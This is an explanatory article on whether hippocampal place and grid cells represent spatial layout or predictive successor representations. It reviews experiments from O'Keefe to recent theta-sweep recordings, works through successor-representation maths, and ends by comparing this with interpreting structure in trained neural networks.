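# Do place cells map space or predict experience? The hippocampal dispute and what it shows about reading neural networks

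## What are place cells and grid cells, and why is it unclear what they model?

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the brain's medial temporal lobe. Each one fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies one of the hippocampus's two main inputs. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists usually describe both kinds of cell as parts of a map of space. John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser shared a Nobel Prize in 2014 for discovering these cells, described in the prize citation as forming "a positioning system in the brain". A rival description, that place cells model what is likely to come next, has since gained support. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) argued for it in *The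 hippocampus as a predictive map*, and it fits many of the classic recordings about as well as the older description.

Suppose a rat is foraging in a square box, and one of its cells fires whenever it is in the north-east corner. The cell might represent the corner's location, which is a certain distance and direction from every other spot on the floor. It might instead represent where the rat is likely to go next. From that corner, the rat will probably soon be beside the north or east wall, and it can't reach the south-west corner without crossing the box. A cell that fires more the closer the rat is to the corner would fire in nearly the same spots as a cell that fires more the likelier the rat is to visit the corner soon. Stachenfeld and colleagues concede that in an open room, the fields their own theory predicts "look essentially the same" as the roughly circular, gradually fading fields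 of the standard account, because a rat that wanders at random reaches nearby spots sooner than distant ones.

The overlap is easy to check in a toy version where the box is divided into nine equal squares and the rat can step only into a square that shares an edge with its own. Measured in square widths, the centres of the other squares are 1, 1.41, 2, 2.24 or 2.83 from the centre of the north-east square, and reaching them takes at least 1, 2, 2, 3 or 4 steps respectively. A more distant square never takes fewer steps, so sorting the squares by distance also roughly sorts them by order of arrival.

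### How a place field is measured

To find a place field, experimenters implant fine electrodes close to the cell, let the animal run about, and track its position with a camera. Each time the cell fires a pulse, or spike, they put a dot on the animal's path at the point it had reached. A dense patch of dots may only mean that the animal sat there for a long time, so they also divide the floor into small bins and compute for each one

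$$\text{firing rate} = \frac{\text{spikes fired while the animal was in the bin}}{\text{seconds the animal spent in the bin}}$$

Colouring the bins by firing rate gives a rate map. *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues, 2005) uses red for the highest rate and dark blue for zero. In these colours, a typical place cell's map has one red patch on a dark blue background.

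This procedure matters to the dispute because a rate map plots firing only against position. The averaging discards everything else about the moment of each spike, including which way the rat was running, where it had just been and where it went next. If a cell's firing really depended on where the rat was about to go, the rate map would still show a neat patch in a corner, as long as the rat tended to travel between the same spots in the same order. A rate map is therefore good evidence that firing depends on something correlated with position, but much weaker evidence about what that something is.

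### From Tolman's maze rats to the lattice

The idea of a map in the head is older than the recordings. In 1948 the Berkeley psychologist Edward Tolman argued that a rat in a maze builds a cognitive map, a tentative record of routes and of how the parts of its surroundings relate, and that this map determines which way it goes. He was arguing against colleagues who explained the rat's progress by links between stimulus and response, with each sight or smell triggering the next turn. Tolman thought some maps were narrow and others broad. A narrow "strip" map has a single path to the goal and is of little use once the starting point or route changes. A broad map takes in enough of the surroundings for the rat to find a new way. Tolman called both of them cognitive maps, although a strip map is hardly more than a record of what follows what, while a broad map starts to look like geometry.

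O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) reported the first cells that looked like parts of such a map in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*. Their evidence was preliminary, as they said. At University College London, they recorded 76 units (a unit is a signal attributed to a single neuron) from 23 freely moving rats, each on a raised platform of 24 by 36 centimetres with a white curtain around three sides. Of these units, 21 fired with behaviour such as sniffing and walking, 14 with arousal or attention, and 2 in a way that seemed to involve the animal's expectations. They could not interpret the activity of another 31. The remaining 8 fired only or most strongly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way.

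As the experimenters coaxed or pushed the rat around the platform, the clearest of the 8 cells fired only over a limited range of positions and headings, and only while a hand held the animal firmly around the shoulder. It stopped firing when they switched off the lights. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a "spatial reference map", based on these cells and the fact that rats with hippocampal damage do badly in mazes. Seven years later, O'Keefe and Conway (1978) described the cells more simply, as firing when the animal is in one part of an environment and not in other parts.

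O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's proposal included prediction from the beginning. They suggested that the cells for one orientation, combined with a signal that the rat is moving or about to move, would tend to activate the cells for the next orientation, so the map would "anticipate" what the rat was going to sense. One of their two expectation units fired whenever the rat sniffed at its own water dish, but not when it sniffed at another. When they covered the dish with a glass beaker, the cell fired on the rat's first visit, fired less on the second, then stopped until they took the beaker away. A map of space can therefore support prediction, so evidence that the hippocampus helps an animal predict does not count against such a map. The dispute is only about whether the cells model the layout of the room, from which a brain could work out predictions, or directly model what tends to follow what.

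O'Keefe set out the full theory with Lynn Nadel in their book *The hippocampus as a cognitive map* (1978). Summarising it a year later, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) complained that Tolman had used the idea of a map in a "loose and ill-defined way". Their own map is a set of place representations, joined by rules that represent the distances and directions between places. In their theory, the animal learns these distances and directions from its own movements as it explores. It can then head for a place it cannot perceive, by any open route. O'Keefe and Nadel assigned simpler ways of navigating, such as heading for a light or turning right at a corner, to other brain systems.

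O'Keefe and Nadel also wanted the map's framework to be absolute, meaning that it stays fixed while the animal moves. They illustrated this with two balls on a billiard table. To someone standing at one end, the red ball is to the left of the blue one. From the other end, it is to the right, though neither ball has moved relative to the table. The table corresponds to the map's fixed framework. Following Kant, they thought that the brain imposes this framework on its sensations rather than deriving it from them. Whatever its origin, the framework represents distance and direction, which don't depend on where the animal likes to go.

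A place field alone gives no unit of length, but grid cells seemed to provide one. Hafting and colleagues let rats run in a circular enclosure two metres across and found that the scattered firing spots of entorhinal cells formed a pattern that hadn't been visible in the smaller boxes usually used. To test how regular the pattern was, they slid a copy of each rate map over the original and recorded how well the two matched at every offset. Firing spots arranged in equilateral triangles produce a central peak surrounded by six others, all equally far from the centre and 60 degrees apart. The 45 cells they tested in this enclosure gave that result. Spacing ranged from 39 to 73 centimetres across cells, but typically varied by only about 3 centimetres within a single cell's lattice.

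Neighbouring cells had lattices with the same spacing and orientation but with firing spots in different positions, so a few cells together could cover the whole floor. In a larger enclosure, the lattice extended with more firing spots at the same density. When the team turned a card on the wall by 90 degrees, the lattices of all 24 cells tested turned with it. The lattice survived in total darkness, although in most cells the firing spots blurred or shifted a little. Hafting and colleagues concluded that the entorhinal cortex holds part of a map of the spatial environment, probably one that the rat updates by adding up its own movements. This interpretation is natural because the lattice looks so much like graph paper, but these rats too were running over open floors, where the layout and the usual order of events are closely linked. Stachenfeld and colleagues interpret the same lattice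 as a compressed summary of predictions.

### One diagram, two targets

If cells map a room, relations among the cells must mirror relations among places. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes it as a pairing of internal items with external ones in which the patterns of relations match, and gives place cells as perhaps the most famous example. Cells with adjacent place fields tend to excite one another and to be active together, so co-activity among the cells corresponds to nearness among the places. The two relations can be of different kinds, so cells for neighbouring places don't have to be next to each other in the brain.

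Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, states the condition formally. Let $V$ be a relation among internal items $v$, and $H$ a relation among outside items $h$. The two structures correspond if there is a function $f$ that maps the internal items onto the outside ones such that, for every pair,

$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

For place cells, $f$ takes each cell to the location of its field, $V$ could be "is strongly co-active with", and $H$ could be "is close to". The domain that an internal structure models is its target. The formula does not determine the target, because it requires only a suitable function and a suitable relation, and one set of cells can satisfy it for several domains at once.

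Underground maps, which Artiga counts among the paradigm cases of structural representation, show how this happens. Suppose a diagram has dots for stations and lines between some of the dots. A line could mean that track runs directly from one station to the other, which would make the diagram a picture of the network. It could also mean that a train calling at one station calls next at the other, which would make the diagram a summary of the timetable's connections. On a small metro where every train stops at every station and trains use every stretch of track in both directions, the two relations hold between exactly the same pairs of stations. The diagram then fits both perfectly, and examining it won't show which one it models.

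This is target indeterminacy, which occurs when the facts considered so far fit two or more candidate targets equally well. More facts may settle which target is right. Suppose the operator stops running trains on one stretch for the winter but leaves the rails in place. If the staff who maintain the diagram erase that line, they were tracking the timetable. If they leave it, they were probably tracking the network. Knowing what people use the diagram for would also help, which is why most philosophers in this area ask for an exploited correspondence, meaning one that the system's processing uses and that explains the system's success.

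Williams points out that a match with one domain can be a side effect of a match with another. Someone who drew the rail diagram from the timetable alone would still produce a decent plan of the track, because trains run on track. Similarly, if the cells had learned only which places follow which, their activity would still match the layout of the room, because a rat has to cross the floor to get from one corner to the opposite one. The match with the room would be real, but the cells would be modeling the order of places rather than the room itself.

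### Three candidates

One possibility, proposed by O'Keefe and Nadel, is that the hippocampal cells model the layout of space, meaning the distances and directions among places. This layout changes when a wall moves but not when the rat's habits change.

Another is the transition structure among places, meaning the probability that the animal will go from each place to each other place next. These probabilities depend on the room, since walls block some moves, and on the animal's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its moves. For a rat trained to run clockwise round a ring, the spot just behind its tail is a few centimetres away, but the rat runs almost a full lap to reach it. Stachenfeld and colleagues write that "place cells do not encode place per se". They propose that the cells' firing reflects how often the animal can expect to visit each place from where it is now, with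 later visits counting for less. This quantity is known as the successor representation.

The remaining candidate is the set of latent states that best predict experience. A latent state is a hidden state that a learner infers from a run of observations because it helps to predict them. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a child who sees a banana from many angles and extracts what stays the same across the changing views, the banana. Latent states can also be more abstract, and they need not correspond to places. If food turned up in the north-east corner only on mornings when a lamp was lit, that corner would be one place but two latent states, one with the lamp on and one with it off. In The Transmitter's *Expanded view of hippocampal function comes into focus*, Weinan Sun, a neurobiologist at Cornell University, says researchers can think of place cells more as "state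 cells", which reflect what is going on as well as where the animal is.

Transition structure and latent states are easy to confuse because both involve prediction. An account based on transitions among places takes the places as given and describes the transitions between them, while a latent-state account leaves open what the states are. On the latent-state view, places may simply be the states that predict best when a rat is alone in an empty box. The two accounts can be combined, because the mathematics that Stachenfeld and colleagues use works for any set of states, including pictures in a sequence.

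Researchers also disagree more broadly about what the hippocampus is for. In *Using multi-task experiments to test principles of hippocampal function*, Han, Donoghue and colleagues (2023) describe one view that it is primarily for space, another that it is primarily for remembering events, and a more recent one that it is a general system for relations of any kind. They consider the question open. Even an answer would not by itself settle what place cells model, because a hippocampus that exists mainly to store memories could still store them on a map of the room.

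Trained neural networks raise the same question, because researchers keep finding internal structures in them that match more than one domain. Williams notes that in some language models, the more similar two colours are, the more similar the activity their names produce. The activity could match the colours as a side effect of matching how people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in text.

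## Why do many researchers hold that place cells map physical space?

O'Keefe and Nadel proposed that place cells represent distances and directions. If so, we should be able to predict from the layout of a space how moving a wall or a landmark will change the cells' firing fields, regardless of where the animal has just been or is about to go.

Early results fitted the idea of a map fairly well. *The Hippocampus Book* (2007), a textbook, describes how O'Keefe and Conway hung four objects around a T-shaped maze inside a curtain. When they rotated the objects, the place fields rotated too, and most fields survived as long as any two of the four objects remained. Bob Muller and John Kubie used a plain enclosure with one white card on the wall. When they turned the card, the fields turned by the same angle but stayed the same distance from the wall. Rats blind from birth also have normal place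 fields, apart from lower firing rates, so the cells can't just be responding to what the rat sees.

### Stretching the box

The card in Muller and Kubie's experiment supplied a direction, but it was unclear what supplied the distance. O'Keefe and Neil Burgess found out by accident in 1996, when O'Keefe wanted to know how far he could alter a box before place cells remapped. Remapping is a change in where, or how strongly, place cells fire after something in the situation changes. He and Burgess used wooden planks to build a small square (61 by 61 centimetres), a large square (122 by 122) and two rectangles (61 by 122), one lying along the room and the other across it. They recorded the same cells in all four boxes while rats foraged, and often swapped the floor coverings so that smells and textures couldn't guide the animals.

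The expected remapping did not happen. Colin Lever, then a student in the laboratory, recalls that O'Keefe described the paper as "what you can learn from an interesting failure" (Lever (2026), in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*). Most cells fired in predictable places across the four boxes. One cell might fire in the south-west corner of all four, while another's field stretched with the box, and some of the stretched fields split in two. For most cells, the field's shape and position depended on the distance to two or more walls, usually of the box but occasionally of the room. No cell followed the shape of the box itself. *The Hippocampus Book* reports that no cell turned its field by 90 degrees between the two rectangles or fired only in the squares, as a cell that followed the box's shape would have done.

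Burgess explained the pattern by supposing that each place cell adds up several inputs, each of which is strongest when a wall lies at a particular distance in a particular compass direction. Later versions of the model attribute these inputs to neurons called boundary vector cells. By the definition in *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, such a cell's firing depends only on where the rat is relative to boundaries, whichever way it is facing. Lee, Keinath and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying representational structure in CA1 to benchmark theoretical models of cognitive mapping*, use a standard formula for it. A cell with preferred distance $d$ and preferred direction $\varphi$ responds to a piece of wall at distance $r$ and direction $\theta$ in proportion to

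$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-d)^2}{2\sigma_{\text{rad}}^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-\varphi)^2}{2\sigma_{\text{ang}}^2}\right).$$

The response is greatest when the wall is at the preferred distance and direction. The two $\sigma$ terms set how quickly the response falls off, and $\sigma_{\text{rad}}$ is larger for cells that prefer distant walls, so those cells are less precise. A place cell adds up a few of these inputs and fires only where the total passes a threshold.

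A simple example shows how this splits a field. Suppose a place cell has two inputs, one that peaks 30 centimetres from the west wall and one that peaks 31 centimetres from the east wall, and each contributes 1 at its peak. In a box 61 centimetres wide, the peaks coincide and the total there is 2. When the box doubles in width, the peaks are 30 and 91 centimetres from the west wall. If $\sigma_{\text{rad}}$ is 20 centimetres, the total is now about 1 at each peak and about 0.6 halfway between them. A cell with a threshold of 0.8 would have two fields in the wide box, and a cell with a threshold of 1.5 would be silent there. If $\sigma_{\text{rad}}$ were more than about 30 centimetres, the peaks would merge into one broad field. O'Keefe and Burgess saw both stretched and split fields, as well as a cell whose firing faded step by step as they widened the box. Real fields stretch somewhat less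 than the walls move, which *Unweaving the Cognitive Map*, a personal history of the research, attributes to the animal's sense of its own movement.

The model also predicted an effect that nobody had built into it. A boundary vector cell should respond to a free-standing barrier just as it does to an outer wall, so putting a barrier in the box should give some place cells a second field. Lever observed this in the late 1990s. He then looked for the boundary vector cells themselves, which were still hypothetical. In 2003 he began to find them in the subiculum, a region that receives output from the hippocampus. They fired at the edge of a drop much as they did at a wall, even though rats behave differently at the two, rearing up against walls and peering over drops. When he moved two adjoining tables 13 centimetres apart, the cells gained an extra field along the new edge.

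This is good evidence that cells in the region carry spatial quantities, but it does not show that place cells only add up signals about walls. In Lever's recordings, place cells remapped between walled and wall-less environments while boundary vector cells kept firing as before. Place cells that at first fired alike in square and circular boxes also came to fire differently in the two over days or weeks, though the boxes had not changed.

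### Ten shapes of one room

Four boxes allow only a few comparisons between theories' predictions, so Lee and colleagues used ten shapes. They put seven mice in an arena 75 centimetres square, treated it as a three-by-three grid, and walled off different squares to make each shape. Each mouse explored one shape a day for 40 minutes, for up to 31 days. Miniature head-mounted microscopes detected fluorescence from active cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus rich in place cells. The team recorded 5,413 neurons over 207 sessions.

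They then divided every rate map into its grid squares and measured how similar the cells' firing in each square was to their firing in every other square, both within and between shapes. The resulting tables of similarities were so alike across mice that the researchers could not tell which mouse a table came from. If each mouse's habits had shaped its cells' firing, we might expect the tables to differ more, though mice wandering freely in the same arena probably have similar habits.

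Any theory of place cells implies a table that can be compared with the real one. Lee and colleagues began with three simple rules. Under the first, two squares are similar if they are close together in the arena; under the second, if they have walls on the same sides; and under the third, if mice move through them in similar ways. All three matched the real table better than chance, but only the wall rule did as well as the noise in the data allowed. The movement rule was a crude stand-in for the predictive map hypothesis, since it used only where a mouse was from one half-second to the next, whereas the successor representation predicts further ahead.

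A fairer test used simulated cells moving along the mice's actual paths. Place cells built from boundary vector cells matched the recordings as closely as noise allowed. So did a predictive version, in which each model neuron learned to predict the boundary vector cells' future firing, with later firing counting for less. When the predictive model used ordinary place cells as inputs, it did about as well as those place cells alone, which was clearly worse than either version built from boundary vector cells. The choice of inputs therefore mattered much more than adding prediction. Lee and colleagues conclude that behaviour adds little to a description of these cells. But because both the predictive and non-predictive versions built from boundary vector cells matched the recordings, the experiment can't show whether place cells represent nearby walls or predict them.

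The result also doesn't fully support O'Keefe and Nadel's version of the map. Models that gave each location its own place in a single fixed framework failed to explain the similarities within a shape, because fields tended to repeat in parts of the arena with similar walls. A cell that fires in two such parts carries information about geometry but doesn't identify a single place.

Defenders of the predictive view can also point to *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, in which a predictive model trained on recorded rat paths produced units that resembled boundary vector cells. A standard test requires the boundary vector formula to fit a cell's rate map with a correlation above 0.7. By that test, 35.6% of the model's units qualified, compared with 41.1% of 1,285 cells recorded in the subiculum and a much smaller share of ordinary place cells used as a control. Lever's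 discovery confirmed a prediction of the boundary model, but a system that learns to predict movement inside walls may develop similar cells.

### Sweeps off the edge of the track

Evidence from a much faster timescale is harder to explain by the transitions an animal has experienced. While a rat runs, activity in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex rises and falls eight to ten times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded an average of 769 cells at once in and around the entorhinal cortex of 16 rats. For every hundredth of a second, they worked out the position in the box where the cells' usual firing best matched their current activity.

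Within a single theta cycle, the best match typically moved outwards from the rat in a straight line for about 22 centimetres, some 24 degrees to one side of the direction of its head. On the next cycle it moved out on the other side. Vollan and colleagues call these movements sweeps. They detected one in 48% of cycles overall and in 73% for the three rats with more than 1,000 recorded cells, so they may have missed many sweeps because they recorded too few cells. The direction alternated in about 80% of sequences of three sweeps, compared with 61% when they shuffled the order. The sweeps were stronger in grid cells than in other cells. Place cells in the hippocampus had sweeps too, about 19 milliseconds later, perhaps because the sweeps reach them from the entorhinal cortex.

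In an open box, most sweeps cross floor that the rat already knows, so Vollan and colleagues moved some rats to raised tracks. These included a straight two-metre track and a "wagon wheel", a ring 1.5 metres across with two crossbars. The sweeps kept alternating, which took them off the side of the track and over empty space the rat had never visited and couldn't enter. In the open box, sweeps also passed through the opaque walls, and the team found these sweeps in place cells as well as grid cells.

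Sweeps into unvisited places are hard to decode because researchers can't make a rate map for somewhere the animal hasn't been. Grid cells keep the same firing relations to one another across environments, so the team could interpret their activity on the track using rate maps from an earlier session in an open box. They also fitted a statistical model to the track recordings alone, starting from the rat's true path and repeatedly adjusting the position at each instant to fit the cells' activity better. After 150 rounds, the fitted path darted off both sides of the track.

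A record of experienced transitions should not produce sweeps like these. The successor representation counts expected future visits, and a spot 20 centimetres to the side of a raised track has never been visited. A model trained only on the rat's own movements would predict no visits there from anywhere, and might not include that spot as a state at all. Its sweeps should run along the track. Earlier decoders could match activity only to places the rat had visited, so they would have missed a sweep into the space beside a maze or assigned it to the nearest arm. This may explain why earlier recordings seemed to show sweeps going down the left and right arms in turn as the rat neared a fork, as if it were weighing its options. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* tested this idea with simulated entorhinal sweeps that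 ignored the shape of a T-maze. When decoded from place cells with fields on or near the maze, the sweeps appeared to alternate between the two arms.

A defender of prediction could reply that these rats had foraged in open boxes for at least ten sessions before surgery. In an open box, a step to the left does lead to the spot on the left, and expectations learned there might carry over to the track. This is plausible, but it makes the predictive hypothesis much less distinctive, because a model of what would happen if the animal could step in any direction, regardless of obstacles or its habits, is very nearly a model of the layout.

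Another reply is that the wiring produces sweeps, so they don't reveal what the cells model. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* explains them by a kind of fatigue, in which cells that have just fired are harder to activate again, so activity moves to the other side on the next cycle. Vollan and colleagues found that sweeps persist in REM sleep, when the animal isn't inspecting its surroundings. If sweeps are this automatic, the slower firing rates that make up a rate map could still be predictive. The point also weakens the spatial reading, since a sweep through an opaque wall can't give a rat information about a space it has never seen.

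The position signal in sweeps can also depend on where the animal is trying to go. Burgess (2025), in *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, describes recordings from a maze that separates the direction of the rat's movement from the directions of its head and its goal. The sweeps in that maze pointed towards the goal, which is still compatible with a spatial map.

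### When near means next

Outside the sweep recordings, most of this evidence comes from moving or adding walls, which changes both the shape of the space and how an animal can move through it. When O'Keefe and Burgess doubled the length of a box, a rat also needed longer to get from one end to the other. When Lee and colleagues closed off part of the arena, they gave the neighbouring squares new walls and removed some of the moves a mouse could make from them. Lever's barrier added a boundary and forced a detour.

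*The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* describes an experiment in which researchers removed an enclosure's boundaries bit by bit until only thin poles were left. The place fields broke down, although the poles gave the animal enough information to work out its position. The boundary vector model can account for this because a pole takes up little of the animal's surroundings and so provides little input. The predictive map hypothesis can also account for it, because walls limit where a rat can go next and poles hardly do. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters have to keep the walls in place and change the routes, for instance by locking doors between rooms the rat already knows.

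## What does the predictive map theory claim, and when does it differ from a map of space?

We need an exact account of what a predictive cell computes before we can predict what a locked door should do to a place field. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman took their account from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research on agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) had proposed that such an agent should represent two states as similar when similar states tend to follow them. Dayan called this the successor representation.

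Stachenfeld and colleagues give the example of a person leaving work, who will soon be on the road, may then collect children from school, and will later be at home. The successor representation of "leaving work" lists these later states and gives each a number, which is higher for states the person will reach sooner or visit more often.

### Counting future visits

Write $M(s,s')$ for the number of visits to state $s'$ that an animal now in state $s$ can expect to make, with later visits counting for less:

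$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the animal's state after $t$ steps, and $\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')$ is 1 if that state is $s'$ and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the paths the animal might take, weighted by their probability. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.8, being in $s'$ counts as 1 now, 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two, and so on. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 5, so each row of the table divides a total of 5 among the states. This total is also a rough measure of how many steps ahead the table covers.

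There is a shortcut that avoids averaging over paths. Let $T$ be the table of one-step probabilities, so that $T(s,s')$ is the chance that the animal's next state is $s'$. Multiplying $T$ by itself gives the two-step probabilities, $T^2$, and so on. Therefore

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2T^2 + \dots = (I-\gamma T)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The last step is the matrix version of the school formula $1+x+x^2+\dots = 1/(1-x)$. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, start counting at the next step rather than the present one, which gives $T(I-\gamma T)^{-1}$. Multiplying their table by $\gamma$ and adding $I$ turns it into the version given here.

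Each one-step probability combines the animal's policy with the layout of the room:

$$T(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's probability for move $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that this move leads to $s'$. A wall changes $P$, and a new habit changes $\pi$. A pure map of distances and directions has nothing corresponding to $\pi$, and most of the differences between the two hypotheses come from this.

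As an invented illustration, suppose four rooms, A, B, C and D, form a ring with a door between each pair of neighbours. At every step, a walker leaves its room by one of the two doors, chosen at random, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. To find the expected visits to B, notice that A and C are in the same position, since each has one door to B and one to D. Both of B's doors lead to a room of this kind, and so do both of D's. So $M(B,B)=1+0.8\,M(A,B)$, where the 1 counts the present visit, and $M(D,B)=0.8\,M(A,B)$. From A, the walker goes to B or D with equal probability:

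$$M(A,B)=0.8\times\tfrac12\,[M(B,B)+M(D,B)]=0.4+0.64\,M(A,B).$$

Solving this gives $M(A,B)=1.111$, and from there $M(B,B)=1.889$ and $M(D,B)=0.889$.

### Why moved food is easier than a locked door

An agent needs to know how much reward it can expect from each state, which is called the state's value. If $R(s')$ is the reward for being in $s'$, the value of $s$ is

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

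Suppose each visit to B yields food worth 10 and the other rooms have none. The value of A is then 10 × 1.111, or 11.11. If the food moves to C, the walker only has to update its record of where the food is. It multiplies 10 by $M(A,C)$, which is 0.889, to get A's new value of 8.89 without exploring again.

Reinforcement learning has two older ways of estimating value. A model-free agent stores only the values, so when the food moves, it has to relearn them all from experience. A model-based agent stores $T$ and $R$ and simulates what would happen. This lets it adapt to nearly any change but takes a lot of computation. The successor representation falls between the two because the agent has already done the slow step of adding up future visits.

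The saved table $M$ becomes out of date when someone locks the door between A and B. From A, the walker can now go only to D, and from B only to C. This changes four of the sixteen entries in $T$ but all sixteen in $M$. $M(A,B)$ falls from 1.111 to 0.423, and $M(C,B)$ falls from 1.111 to 0.899, although C's doors still work. Suppose the food is back in B, and the walker is in D and has seen the lock but still has its old $M$. It will give A and C the same value, 11.11, and may well set off for A, which is now a dead end. The correct values are 4.23 for A and 8.99 for C.

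*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes the same contrast in two kinds of maze task that go back to Tolman. In latent learning, an animal explores a maze before discovering where the reward is. In a detour task, it learns a route and then finds it blocked. An agent that relies on a stored successor representation can use the new reward location at once, but it can't work out the detour until it has relearned the representation.

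Carvalho and colleagues say the successor representation discards information about individual transitions. This is true of any single entry, but an agent with a perfect copy of the whole table could recover the transitions, since $T=(I-M^{-1})/\gamma$. It could then delete the locked door from $T$ and compute a new $M$. This would require the kind of long calculation that storing $M$ is supposed to avoid, and small errors in a learned table could badly distort the result.

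Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people for this pattern in an experiment that Carvalho and colleagues review. Participants learned two short chains of states. State 1 led to 3 and then to 5, which paid $10, while state 2 led to 4 and then to 6, which paid $1. They then relearned only the second half of each chain. In one condition, the payments had swapped. In another, only the links had swapped, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. In both conditions, state 2 had become the better starting point, though participants had not seen states 1 and 2 again.

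Someone using only a successor representation would remember that 1 leads to 5 and 2 leads to 6, so they would choose correctly after the payments were swapped but wrongly after the links were swapped. The participants adapted to both changes, as a model-based learner would, but did significantly better when the payments were swapped.

That difference could mean that people learn about links more slowly than about payments. So the researchers added a condition where participants chose their own path and a state they had learned to avoid became rewarding. Only the rewards changed, but the avoided state would hardly appear in a table of expected visits. Participants did about as poorly as after a change of links, and slow learning about links can't explain that. The researchers concluded that people combine the two methods. The result makes it more plausible that brains store something like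 $M$, but evidence from choices doesn't show that place cells store it.

Success at a detour would not rule the theory out either. Russek and colleagues propose two ways to correct a successor representation. One recomputes it from stored one-step transitions when the agent has to choose, and the other updates it between choices by replaying past experience. An animal using either method could solve a detour and still have place cells that fire in proportion to $M$.

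### Learning from one step at a time

An agent doesn't need to know $T$ in order to learn $M$. It can begin with a guess, $\hat M$, and correct it after every move. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, an earlier paper than their main statement of the theory, use this rule for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$\hat M(s,j)\leftarrow \hat M(s,j)+\eta\left[\mathbb{1}(s=j)+\gamma \hat M(s',j)-\hat M(s,j)\right].$$

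The agent applies this update to every state $j$. The first two terms in the brackets add the present visit, if $s$ is $j$, to the discounted visits to $j$ that the agent expects from its new position. Subtracting the old estimate from this new one gives the prediction error. The learning rate $\eta$, often 0.1, sets what fraction of the error the agent corrects in each update. This method is called temporal-difference learning because it compares predictions made at successive moments.

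Suppose the walker goes from A to D after the door between A and B has been locked. Its estimate of $M(A,B)$ is 1.111, and its estimate of $M(D,B)$ is 0.889. The error is 0.8 × 0.889 − 1.111, or −0.4, so the estimate from A drops to 1.071. Repeating only this move would never lower it below 0.711, which is well above the correct 0.423, because the estimate from D is also out of date. The walker has to visit the other rooms before its estimate from A can be fully corrected. If place cells learn in this way, their fields should change gradually over many visits.

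It isn't clear that the hippocampus could apply such a rule. In *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023) note that researchers know of no hippocampal network that does error-driven temporal-difference learning. They suggest that a simpler combination of spike-timing-dependent plasticity and phase precession gives nearly the same result. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection strengthens when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens when it fires just after. This works only over tens of milliseconds, and a rat can take seconds to run from one place field to another. But with phase precession, each place cell fires progressively earlier in the theta cycle as the rat crosses its field, so cells for successive places fire in the right order within a single cycle.

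George and colleagues simulated an agent running in one direction around a five-metre loop for 30 minutes. Connections formed between 50 cells in CA3 and cells in CA1, which receives signals from CA3. The researchers compared these connections with a table learned by the temporal-difference rule. The connections accounted for 87% of the variance in the table, or 63% when they removed phase precession from the simulation. For a more natural path through two connected rooms, the figure was 74%.

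*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) proved that another spike-timing rule is mathematically equivalent to a form of temporal-difference learning. In its network, connections between cells for neighbouring places form first, and connections between cells for more distant places build on them. The same rule works at running speed and during replay, when the hippocampus rapidly reactivates past sequences at rest. *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* (Fang, Aronov and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a network whose cells feed back on one another. If the connection strengths match $T$, the activity settles into $M$, because each pass through the connections adds the next term of the series $I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots$.

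Several models describe how hippocampal circuits might learn a successor representation, but none shows that they do. The model from George and colleagues depends on theta and treats a sweep as a compressed version of the animal's current path. Vollan and colleagues complicate this model because they recorded sweeps that left that path, even into places where the rat had never been. If plasticity acts on such sweeps, it may link places between which the rat has never travelled, and the learned representation would then look more like a map of space.

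### Rows are moments and columns are place fields

To connect $M$ with recordings, Stachenfeld and colleagues assign each place cell a state. When the animal is in $s$, the cell assigned to $s'$ fires at a rate proportional to $M(s,s')$, so the population's activity is proportional to row $s$ of the table. In room A of the ring, the cells for A, B, C and D would fire in the ratio 1.889 : 1.111 : 0.889 : 1.111. A downstream neuron could compute the value of A by weighting each cell's firing by the reward in its room and summing.

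A rate map shows one cell's firing at many positions, so it corresponds to a column. B's column holds the expected visits to B from every starting point, so the cell for B fires wherever the animal is likely to go to B soon. The cells active at any moment therefore represent places the animal is likely to reach soon, and each cell's field extends back over the places that lead to its state. If a rat usually runs to the right, the cells for places to its right will be active, and their fields will stretch to the left.

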